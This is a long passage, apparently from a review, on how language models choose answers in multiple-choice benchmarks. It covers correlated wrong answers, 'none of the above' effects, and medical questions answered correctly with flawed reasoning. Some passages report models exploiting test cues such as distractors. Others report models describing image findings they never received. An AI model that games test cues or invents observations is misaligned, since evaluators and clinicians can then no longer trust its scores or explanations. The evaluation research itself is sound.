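The models in Raman and colleagues' study could read the question, so inferring a missing question cannot explain the main gap. Eliminating options through knowledge might explain some of it. Balepur and colleagues found this strategy in chains of thought written with the question present, and they noticed that shallow cues usually appeared only after the model had solved the problem. A model that rules out three options because it knows they are false knows something about the subject, but it may still be unable to produce the fourth answer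 unless it is listed.

### When the correct option is missing

A "none of the above" option makes elimination riskier because the correct answer may not be among the other options. Raman and colleagues replaced the correct answer with this option in one question out of *k*, and replaced a random distractor in the rest. Other researchers have tried a similar replacement in medical questions.

When the models saw only the options, the reasoning models' lead over the others shrank from 12.6 percentage points to 5.3. The reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Their chains of thought often described the task as a trick question. Their lead may therefore have shrunk partly because they guessed wrongly about the test, as well as because they lost useful clues.

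With the question visible, reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower when they reasoned first and then received a list with "none of the above" than when they saw the ordinary options from the start. The largest DeepSeek R1 model in the study was right 85% of the times it chose "none of the above", but it chose that option in only 58% of the cases where the option was correct. In the other cases, it usually picked a distractor, either because its own answer was wrong or because it abandoned a correct answer that was not on the list.

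### What a chosen distractor shows about the mistake

In the 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, Raman and colleagues report that the wrong option a model chooses often gives a misleading picture of its mistake. Their summary for general readers gives no figure for how often this happens. Similarly, Rebello and Zollman inferred that some students chose the backward curve for the bowling ball only because it was the nearest option.

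Suppose the answer to a word problem is 200, and the distractors are 210, 240 and 35. A model that skips one step gets 230, doesn't find it among the options, and picks 240. Someone who sees only the chosen answer would look for an error that leads to 240, which the model didn't make.

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemma 7B and two small Llama models in late 2024. Newer models have since replaced all five. The questions were 300 school maths problems and 300 logic questions that require combining three facts from a story. In the multiple-choice versions, the last option was "something else", which a model could choose if its answer wasn't listed. Models often chose the number nearest to their own result instead.

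Trained students read the models' working and marked it by hand. An output was faulty if it had a wrong choice, wrong reasoning or both. In about 47% of Gemma's faulty multiple-choice outputs, the model reached one wrong answer in its working and then selected a different wrong option. In about 40% of GPT-4o's faulty outputs, an error in the working simply led to the wrong answer.

The distractors in the maths problems could not have revealed much anyway. One was 5% away from the correct answer, one was 20% away, and one combined numbers from the question using random operations. Song and colleagues wanted the distractors to cover a wide range of mistakes. But unlike the FCI's distractors, they were not based on observed errors, so there is little reason to expect one of them to match a model's mistake.

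### Marking the reasoning as well as the choice

By marking the working separately, Song and colleagues could also count right choices with wrong reasoning, and the reverse. The next table covers the maths problems with five options, where "something else" was correct as often as any other option:

| Model | Correct without options | Correct choice with options | Correct reasoning with options |
|---|---|---|---|
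| GPT-4o | 92% | 89% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 70% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 67% | 81% |
| Gemma 7B | 59% | 54% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 12% | 47% |

Here the options lowered the scores. The models often solved the problem and then chose the wrong letter, particularly when the correct choice was "something else", so false negatives outnumbered false positives. Gemma's last two figures nearly match, but only because its false negatives and false positives cancelled out. When "something else" was never the correct answer, GPT-3.5, Gemma and the larger Llama model all scored higher with options than without. Options can therefore help or hurt depending on whether the correct answer is listed, which fits the effect of "none of the above" in Raman and colleagues' study.

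False positives were much more common in another version of the test, in which "something else" was always the correct option. On the logic questions, GPT-4o chose the correct option 84% of the time but reasoned correctly only 42% of the time, so at least half of its correct choices came with wrong reasoning. This can easily happen because a model that reaches a wrong answer not on the list will also be led to "something else".

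The difference was even wider with true-or-false questions. When the correct answer to a logic question was "true", Gemma gave it 99% of the time but reasoned correctly in 31% of cases. When the correct answer was "false", Gemma was right only 19% of the time, so it was mostly answering "true" regardless of the question.

The students counted reasoning as correct only if every step was right. Different students marked different models' outputs. The lead researcher made spot checks, but some of the differences between models could still reflect differences between markers.

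*Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, presented at a workshop of the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, made reasoning part of the score. It tested 21 models from three families on GPQA questions and 500 questions about Amazon's cloud-computing services. The models had to choose the correct option, show how they reached it and justify their verdict on each option. Scores were 10 to 45 percentage points lower than when only the choice counted. Newer models have since replaced the generation tested.

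The model with the largest fall must have lost credit for at least 45% of its correct choices, since its original score cannot have been above 100%. Its false-positive rate may be lower than the share of correct choices that lost credit, because a model can reach the right answer by sound reasoning and still explain badly why one of the distractors is wrong.

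## The wrong options that language models choose

Two models that each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly may miss the same 20 questions or 20 different ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, both models would miss about four of the same questions. Even on those four, one model might choose option A and the other option C. The chosen options show these differences, which the scores hide. Public leaderboards hold the choices of hundreds of models on the same thousands of questions.

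The usual measure of whether two models make the same mistakes is how often they choose the same option on questions both got wrong. Excluding the other questions keeps two accurate models from looking alike merely because both are usually right. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models that pick among them at random will agree a third of the time. With *k* options, the chance level is 1/(*k* − 1), or one in nine for ten options.

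Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to every pair of models on two leaderboards:

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs above chance | 97.5% | 100% |

Some pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

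Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. On HELM, agreement rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation that either model's accuracy was above average, and by more when both were accurate.

Newer models have replaced those in the study, but a similar pattern appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models. Those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper calls the errors "shared misconceptions", but the choices alone are not enough to establish that the models share the same mistaken beliefs.

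### What chance agreement looks like

The one-third baseline assumes that all three distractors are equally attractive, which is rarely true. Suppose that 70% of the models that miss a question choose one distractor, 20% choose another and 10% choose the third. Two models drawn at random from this group will choose the same one with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. Most of the gap between 33% and HELM's 60% could therefore come from some distractors attracting models in general, even if no two models are especially similar.

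Faulty questions can also lead models to agree on a "wrong" option. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, tested 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found that every pair agreed on wrong options more often than random choice would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option marked wrong. In six of these, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley judged such cases exceptional, so faulty questions cannot explain most of the agreement, but they may explain much of it where it is nearly unanimous.

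Models may also favour certain letters when they are unsure. Two models that lean towards A will agree on wrong answers even if they share no misconception about the subject. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that differences in overall skill did not explain. The largest was a preference for particular letters, but it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) avoids the one-third baseline for this reason. It shuffles each model's wrong letters among the questions, which keeps the model's letter preferences but breaks their connection to the content.

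Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, went further and estimated how attractive each question's distractors were. They tested 38 models on ten groups of benchmarks, asking each question five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate *h*, the average probability that two wrong answers to a question match. If the two models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected share of cases in which both give the same wrong answer, out of those in which at least one is wrong, is:

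expected = *h* × *p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂)

For two models that each miss 20% of questions, with *h* at 0.54, this gives 0.54 × 0.04/0.36 = 0.06. If they actually give the same wrong answer in 15% of those cases, the corrected agreement is (0.15 − 0.06)/(1 − 0.06), or about 0.10. A corrected agreement of zero would mean the two models are no more alike than expected from the other models' answers.

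Pairs of models still differed after this correction, and Tieman and Markou partly predicted the differences from unrelated text. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than apart, since a compression program saves space on patterns that both texts contain. Models with less shared structure in their prose also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of benchmarks. The average correlation was only −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it suggests that agreement depends partly on how similar two models are, as well as on the questions' content.

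Language models can make similar errors even without a list of options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities by giving their own numbers. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 when extreme questions were given less weight. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the shared error very little.

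### A distractor that attracted people but not models

Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, tested models on visual puzzles and found no such tendency to choose the distractor designed to be tempting. They analysed the wrong answers to two kinds of four-option puzzle. In one, the test-taker sees a solid built from cubes and picks the option that shows it rotated. In the other, a sheet of paper is folded and punched, and the test-taker picks the pattern of holes that appears when it is unfolded. In each puzzle, one distractor closely resembled the correct answer.

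If models chose at random among the three wrong options, they would pick the designed distractor in a third of their wrong answers. Their results in both tasks were consistent with this. People favored the designed distractor more clearly, at least in paper folding, where a result as uneven as theirs would occur by chance only 1.4% of the time. But the 30 participants each answered five questions per task and got about 80% right, so the human result rests on only about 30 wrong answers.

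The finding for AI models is also less precise than "spread almost evenly" suggests. Sinha and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for repeated answers to the same question. Given its margins of error, the designed distractor's share of wrong answers could be between about 26% and 50% for rotation, and between 28% and 43% for paper folding. The share also varied between AI models. It was 45% on rotation and 41% on paper folding for InternVL3.5, compared with 27% and 24% for LLaVA.

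These results don't contradict the leaderboard findings, because Sinha and colleagues tested whether models favoured one distractor that people had marked in advance, not whether two models chose the same distractor. Two models could choose the same one even if the designers considered it unremarkable.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. The seven models whose choices they report got between 15% and 36% of these puzzles right, where guessing would give 25%. A model that could solve 7% of the puzzles and guessed on the rest would score about 30%. Guesses need not favour any one wrong option, but a model that can rule out two of them may reliably choose the third. That would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models agree more on their errors.

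The source of the questions may also matter. The leaderboards drew on MMLU, and models trained on text like its source material could have picked up the same wrong associations. *Mind's Eye* generates its shapes with a program to avoid relying on learned knowledge. No experiment has varied difficulty and familiarity separately here, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributes.

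### The same model, asked again

Agreement between two models is hard to interpret if either would choose differently on another try. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, asked several models 1,700 questions eight times each, with the options in their original order once, reversed once and randomly ordered six times. They tracked the content of each option, so a model that chose the same answer in position A and then in position D counted as consistent.

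Their main subject was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities directly to the options it receives instead of writing an answer. The table sets one version of it beside GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI language model:

| | Jev 1.14 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a wrong choice in the original order | 840 | 485 |
| Questions with a wrong choice in at least one of eight orders | 1,079 | 618 |
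| Distinct pairs of question and wrong option | 1,676 | 771 |

Jev chose an average of about 1.6 different distractors per missed question, compared with about 1.2 for GPT-6.1-sol. If Jev had one fixed misconception per question, the last two figures in its column would be equal, but it chose 597 additional distractors on questions it had already missed.

The overall score hid most of the changes in Jev's answers. When the researchers reversed the options, Jev lost 113 correct answers and gained 120, a net gain of seven. On another 176 questions, it switched from one wrong option to another, which right-or-wrong scoring cannot detect.

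Song, Zheng and colleagues also repeated the questions eight times with the options in the same order. Jev made the same choice every time on 84% of questions, and GPT-6.1-sol on 82%. Reordering the options raised the share of questions with changed choices by 26 percentage points for Jev, but only by 2 to 7 points for the six language models. Much of Jev's apparent consistency therefore depended on the order of the options. Testing a model repeatedly in one order can make that effect look like a settled belief.

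Reasoning before answering can make errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off. Each version answered every question eight times. For a question with *n* wrong answers, of which *n*ₐ are the particular answer *a*, the probability that two of them match is:

C = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

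If six of the eight answers are wrong, four choosing B and two choosing C, the chance that two of the wrong answers match is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) = 0.47. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller model's average rose from 0.65 without reasoning to 0.77 with it. The value rose in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and both model sizes. It also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to questions both versions had missed at least twice, so the rise is not simply due to the reasoning version having fewer, harder questions left to miss.

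An experiment with economics problems seems to suggest the opposite. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level problems without answer options, five times each. Half the versions included a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The red herrings lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and models that reason by default lost nearly as much as those with no reasoning mode.

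Akimitsu scored the consistency of answers as (5 − *a*)/5, where *a* is the number of times the answer changed over the five attempts. The red herring lowered this score by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode. The models with no reasoning mode also became less accurate, so Akimitsu concluded that they settled on one wrong answer while reasoning models switched between answers.

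The difference of 0.017 is small, roughly one fewer change of answer in every 12 sets of five attempts, and only five models had no reasoning mode. The score also combines right and wrong answers, so it does not directly measure how often a wrong answer recurred. Althoubi's comparison is better evidence about reasoning itself because everything else about the model stayed the same. Both findings can be true, since a reasoning model may usually repeat its errors and still become slightly less consistent when a problem contains an irrelevant passage.

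### Models and students on the same physics test

With concept inventories, researchers can compare models' wrong choices with those of students. Kortemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, gave GPT-4o 53 physics inventories in English. It averaged 71%, and its scores on individual tests ranged from 27% to 97%. Many of these tests have been online for years, so the questions and answers may have been in a model's training data.

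In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a then-unpublished 21-question test on relative motion. They showed each question to three models 30 times as an image, and compared the results with those of 267 first-year physics students. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89%, and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, 73%. The students averaged 62%.

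There were nine cases in which a model chose one particular distractor in at least 40% of its attempts. In none of them was it the students' most popular distractor. The table shows the most common wrong option on the six questions involved, with its share of all answers:

| Question | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | C (100%) | C (40%) | B (9%) |
| 15 | E (93%) | none | A (30%) |
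| 16 | A (70%) | D (43%) | C (24%) |
| 17 | B (40%) | none | A (27%) |
| 20 | B (47%) | B (87%) | A (42%) |
| 21 | D (57%) | none | A (10%) |

The models' less frequent errors looked more like the students'. In seven of the other 11 cases where a model made mistakes on a question, the wrong option it chose most often was also the students' most common wrong option, though some of these matches could be coincidence.

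*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reports a closer resemblance between models' and students' errors across 3,202 multiple-choice questions. When Llama and Qwen models of various sizes were wrong, they tended to choose the students' most common wrong option. The models given the relative-motion test may have resembled students less because they often misread its drawings.

Tufino and colleagues also found that the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. This is partly because 30 attempts by one model are more like 30 attempts by one student than like a class of 267 students taking the test. A single student might be just as repetitive.

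The most useful evidence comes from the written explanations, which were marked separately for reading the picture, applying the physics and choosing an option that followed from those steps. Question 4 shows a boat moving along a river while a drone flies straight across it. The drone appears to move faster from the boat than from a bridge, because the boat's motion adds a sideways component to the drone's velocity relative to the boat. GPT-5.2 chose C every time, the incorrect option that the answer depends on the actual speeds.

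In all 30 explanations, GPT-5.2 misread the diagram, describing the drone's path as partly along the river, and then applied the physics correctly to reach C, which would be right for that path. Its answers therefore don't show that it misunderstood how perpendicular velocities combine, as a teacher might infer. Gemini 3 Pro misread the diagram in the same way but divided its wrong answers between C and D, in some cases also assuming that boats are slower than drones.

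The wrong answers to question 17, which asks how a pendulum moves in free fall, had another cause. In 40% of its attempts, GPT-5.2 concluded that the pendulum would travel in a straight line. This was not among the options, so it chose a parabola as "the closest description", much like the models that pick the number nearest to their own result.

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 60% to 100% on question 17 but stayed near zero on question 4. More reasoning could correct the physics error in question 17 but did not help with the misread drawing in question 4. The options the model had originally chosen did not show which error reasoning would fix.

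### When a shared answer has a shared explanation

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether attempts that end in the same wrong answer also contain the same mistake. They had Qwen3-8B attempt competition maths problems repeatedly and used another language model to compare the working. In 94% of the problems, two attempts were more likely to share a basic error if they reached the same wrong answer than if they reached different wrong answers.

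This supports using wrong answers as clues, but 94% is the share of problems that followed the pattern, not the share of matching answers that came from matching errors. One problem in the paper asks for the sum of all the radii at which a circle touches a curve. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. Out of 32 attempts, nine gave 9 and four gave 41, each leaving out the other radius. Another six gave 0 because they found only one radius and then added its negative. Some of those six had found 9 and others 41, so the same final answer came from slightly different working.

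These problems had no answer options, so two unrelated mistakes would seldom produce the same number. When a question has only three wrong options, unrelated mistakes can easily lead to the same letter. Liu and colleagues' result therefore does not carry over to multiple-choice tests at full strength.

Different models can also give the same wrong answer for the same reason. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems, out of 198, on which four models all gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format. On the other four problems, the models had failed for the same reason. On one, they all gave an energy per mole where the official answer was per gram, and on another they all counted revolutions in the same wrong way. The energy error arguably reflects a shared convention about units rather than a gap in chemistry knowledge.

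Kim and colleagues, Bradley, and Tieman and Markou compared models' final answers but not the explanations behind them. Their results are good evidence that models often make the same errors, and repeated trials can show whether a model makes an error consistently. The cause could still be a common misconception, a flawed question, a preference for certain letters or a misread picture. Reordering the options and checking the official answers can rule out some of these causes, but neither can distinguish a misconception from a misread picture.

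## Right answers with faulty rationales on medical questions

Doctors can grade a model's explanation of a medical answer part by part, which helps them tell whether the model misread an image or lacked knowledge. They can do this even when the model chose the correct option and its score doesn't reflect the error.

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images, on 207 questions from the Image Challenge. This quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* pairs a medical image with five answer options. GPT-4V had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, each in a separate section. Nine physicians from different specialties answered the questions in their own fields. They then marked each section of GPT-4V's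 response as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the journal's answer and explanation as a guide.

GPT-4V chose the correct option on 81.6% of the questions. The physicians managed 77.8% without looking anything up, a difference that could be due to chance, and 95.2% when they could consult other sources. But the physicians found flaws in 35.5% of the explanations that GPT-4V gave for its correct answers:

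| Part of the explanation | Correct answers with a flaw | Number out of 169 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the image | 27.2% | 46 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% | 21 |
| Recall of medical knowledge | 8.9% | 15 |
| **At least one part** | **35.5%** | **60** |

The three parts add up to 82 flaws in 60 answers, so some explanations had more than one. For 109 questions, or 53% of the total, the choice was correct and the explanation had no flaws.

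Some flaws were more serious than others. On one question, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause. On another, it chose the right diagnosis but gave no sound reason for ruling out a condition that affects the pupils similarly but has a very different cause. The second flaw is closer to a false positive, because telling the two conditions apart is part of making the diagnosis.

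The 35.5% also depends on who did the grading, because a second physician graded only 34 of the responses. On those, agreement was lowest for image reading (kappa 0.47) and highest for reasoning (0.70). Physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws. Weaker graders may have missed some, which would make 35.5% too low, but each physician covered a different specialty, so differences between the questions may explain the pattern instead. Nobody graded the physicians' own explanations, so it's unknown whether doctors reach correct answers with fewer flaws.

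### What newer models do

Newer models do better on the Image Challenge, but they can often answer without the image. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini-high answered 94% of 200 questions correctly. It scored 92.5% with only the text and 91.5% with only the image. The researchers warned that scoring so high without the patient's history may mean the model had memorised questions already online. They attributed ten of its 12 wrong answers to faulty diagnostic logic and two to misread input, but they did not grade the explanations for its 188 correct answers.

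Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 Image Challenge questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer properly without the image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the image and 38% without it, compared with 20% expected from guessing. When the researchers replaced all four distractors with unrelated ones, its score fell to 20% without the image and rose to 91% with it. This suggests that the original distractors had helped the model find the answer, perhaps because it had seen the questions before or had learned which diagnoses tend to appear together. The correct answers it gave without the image are false positives, since these questions are meant to test image reading. Models also sometimes described findings in images they had never received, but the researchers did not count how often.

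A Japanese study graded the explanations of more recent models. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, used questions that are not publicly available online. For the 94 questions from the 2025 exam, two radiologists rated how well each model described the images, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave this a separate rating from the response as a whole. The table counts descriptions with an average rating of 2.5 or less as poor:

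| Model | Wrong answers | Poor image descriptions | Correct answers with a poor description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 13 | at least 2 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 27 | at least 8 of 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19 | 34 | at least 15 of 75 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Even if all 19 of GPT-5.1's wrong answers came with poor descriptions, the other 15 poor descriptions must have come with correct answers. At least one in five of its correct answers therefore came with a poor description of the image. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was between 2% and 16%. Better models still have the problem, although these figures are not directly comparable with the 27% for GPT-4V because the questions and grading scales differed. With an older Gemini model included, the most common fault was describing a lesion that was not there.

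One question was about a pregnant woman with a cyst on her left ovary and a nodule in the cyst wall that looked like cancer. All four models correctly chose a benign endometriotic cyst, while two of five newly certified radiologists chose something else. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side of the body. Gemini 3 Pro gave the nodule's smooth edge, its appearance on the scan and the pregnancy as reasons to think it was harmless. All four answers earned the same score. Newer models have since replaced these four.

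Flawed explanations also occur on questions without images. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika et al., 2026) tested four small open models on the Spanish exam that decides which doctors get specialist training posts. The models had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting every option, and another language model compared these reasons with physicians' commentaries. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of correct answers came with an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option, and the models' confidence in their answers did not reveal which ones.

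This is a demanding standard. If a model has an independent 15% chance of giving an unsound reason for each of three distractors, it will give at least one unsound reason 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³). The grading model also counted vague reasons as wrong, and each reason had to fit in one sentence, so some of these failures may reflect brevity rather than faulty medical reasoning.

### Removing the correct option

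A model that has worked out the right answer should be able to notice when that answer is missing. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of questions written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked that this was now the correct choice, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions, writing out their reasoning first. Three of the results were:

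| Model | Correct on the original | Correct on the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 |

The other three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) lost 18, 23 and 25 correct answers, but the paper's text and table differ on which number belongs to which model. Newer models have since replaced all six.

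Bedi and colleagues argued that a model reasoning through a case should do equally well on both versions, and that a drop suggests it relies on familiar patterns. A model that recognises the correct answer only when it is listed would lose marks. Llama lost at least 26 of its 55 correct answers (47%), and DeepSeek-R1 lost about 10%.

The altered questions may also be harder even for people who know the medicine. Many medical questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, so a test-taker normally only has to pick the best option. In the altered version, the test-taker has to decide that the best remaining option is not good enough, which can be a matter of judgement. The clinician who checked the 100 altered questions excluded 32 of them, so removing the correct option does not always make "none" clearly right. Test-takers may also distrust "none" because it is rarely the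 answer in ordinary exams.

No people answered the altered questions, so the study can't show how much of the drop comes from the format. "None" was also the correct answer to every altered question, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%.

### The same questions in seven forms

In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations better by also asking the questions without options. The questions came from MedQA, Indian medical entrance exams and the medical parts of MMLU, excluding any that depended on the wording of the options. Eleven models answered each question in seven forms. A language model matched the open-ended answers to the original options, and people agreed with it in 95.5% of 300 sampled cases. A second model checked answers that matched none of the options.

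The results for GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, were:

| Form of the question | MedQA | Average of the three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multiple choice | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Correct option always in position D | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| Options without letters | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Options with Roman numerals | 90.3% | 80.8% |
| Select the three wrong options | 93.9% | 90.1% |
| "None of the provided options" is correct | 72.4% | 64.1% |
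| No options | 90.1% | 85.8% |
| **Correct in all seven forms** | **65.9%** | **58.0%** |
| **Correct in all forms except "none"** | **81.9%** | **72.4%** |

The low figure for Roman numerals is surprising, since Cocchieri and colleagues say that form is often the most stable. They may have swapped it with the figure for selecting wrong options, but a swap would not affect the last two rows.

On MedQA's 1,259 remaining questions, GPT-5-mini answered about 1,188 correctly in the standard form. It answered about 830 of those correctly in all seven forms and missed the other 358, or 30%, in at least one. It missed more than half of those 358, about 201, only when "none" was the correct answer. Some of the other misses may reflect ordinary variation between attempts, like GPT-6.1-sol's on repeated questions, because the researchers asked each question only once in each form.

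Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B on MedQA, with similar results. In *ReMedQA*, it scored 83.1% in the standard form and 41.7% when "none" was correct, compared with 81% and 43% in Bedi and colleagues' smaller sample. But it also scored 83.1% in *ReMedQA* with no options. So it missed 58.3% of the questions when "none" was correct but only 16.9% when it had to write its own answer. Even if it missed all of that 16.9% in both forms, at least 41.4% of the questions were ones it answered correctly without options but missed when "none" was correct. Those questions make up at least 71% of its misses when "none" was correct.

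So for most of these misses, the model could find the answer without being shown the correct option. This supports the second explanation, that the "none" option creates a difficulty of its own. MedGemma-4B, a small Google model with medical training, is an extreme case. It answered 73.0% of the MedQA questions correctly without options and 65.7% in the standard form, but only 4.7% when "none" was correct.

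The drop still shows a practical weakness. A doctor who asks a model to choose among three possible diagnoses may have left out the right one, and a model that could have named it may pick from the list anyway. But the drop is poor evidence that a model cannot reason about the case. *ReMedQA* also compares only final answers, so a model could answer all seven forms of a question correctly and still give a faulty explanation.

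### Wrong answers to faulty questions

MedQA scores are now so high that faulty questions can account for much of what models get wrong. GPT-5 scored 95.6%, according to *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*. An earlier OpenAI model, o1, missed 63 of MedQA's 1,273 questions. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) examined those errors in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* and traced all 63 questions to the websites that first published them.

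Of these questions, 26 (41%) were faulty. Fourteen lacked a figure that test-takers needed, including one that asked about a missing graph. The other 12 were ambiguous, and the websites had since corrected them. One described a baby with a heart murmur and asked what was associated with the cause of the murmur. The official answer was a missing piece of chromosome 22, but the description also fitted exposure to alcohol before birth. The website later added that the baby's muscles went into spasm during a blood pressure reading, which points to the chromosome answer. An answer that MedQA marks wrong could therefore be reasonable for the question as the model received it.

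Without the 26 faulty questions, o1's score rises from 95% to 97%. This correction is incomplete because the researchers did not check the 1,210 questions that o1 answered correctly. Some of those may also lack a figure, and o1 could have guessed their answers. Neither o1 nor o3-mini pointed out a problem with any of the 26 questions, while the newer GPT-5.2 did so for six.

Liu, Liu and Wright then read o1's reasoning on the other 37 questions and sorted the errors into four groups. They gave the same 37 questions to three other models:

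| Main error | o1 | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving clues the wrong weight | 11 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Choosing or understanding treatment | 11 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Working out the diagnosis | 9 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Ethics or statistics | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **All errors** | **37** | **22** | **19** | **23** |

In one case of lung cancer, o1 focused on the patient's exposure to asbestos and gave too little weight to his weight loss, anaemia and long history of heavy smoking. A developer might respond to that error differently from a mistake about how a drug works, although each lowers the score by one mark. The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers chose the questions that o1 had failed.

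The models could also miss the same question for different reasons. One question required them to connect a missing antibody, IgA, with coeliac disease and then with a lack of certain vitamins. The correct option listed anaemia and poor coordination, which a lack of vitamin E can cause. o1 linked that option to vitamin E but not to the missing antibody. GPT-4.5 associated the correct option with inherited disorders and ruled it out. o3-mini chose a different option because it was the only one that mentioned antibodies.

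This classification covers only wrong answers. Liu, Liu and Wright acknowledge that it misses false positives, which they call "silent failures". Finding them requires someone to read the explanations for correct answers too, as Jin and colleagues' physicians did.

### Why the explanation matters to a doctor

Doctors seldom choose from a list that is certain to contain the right diagnosis. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on real cases from a South African hospital without giving them options. For 300 cases, specialists had agreed on a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, and a panel of three language models scored the responses against the specialists' answers. Scores for diagnosis and reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.85, so better diagnoses usually came with better reasoning.

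This is encouraging, but the scoring probably accounts for part of the correlation. Reasoning that leads to the wrong diagnosis will rarely match the specialists' reasoning for the right one, so it will tend to score badly. The correlation also does not show how many correct diagnoses had faulty explanations.

A doctor can use the model's explanation to decide whether to trust its diagnosis, even though the explanation may not show how the model reached its answer. A mistake in the explanation may lead the doctor to reject a correct diagnosis, but it can be worse if the doctor doesn't notice the mistake and acts on it. In the ovarian case, GPT-5.1's diagnosis was correct, but anyone who copied its description into the patient's notes would have recorded the cyst on the wrong side.

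Faulty reasoning that gives the right answer in one case can fail in the next. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives the example of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in exams but will misdiagnose a patient whose heart tracing points to another cause. A doctor who sees only the student's correct answers has no warning of this, but if the student's explanation never mentions the heart tracing, the doctor has a reason to check it.

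## Correct puzzle solutions reached by unintended rules

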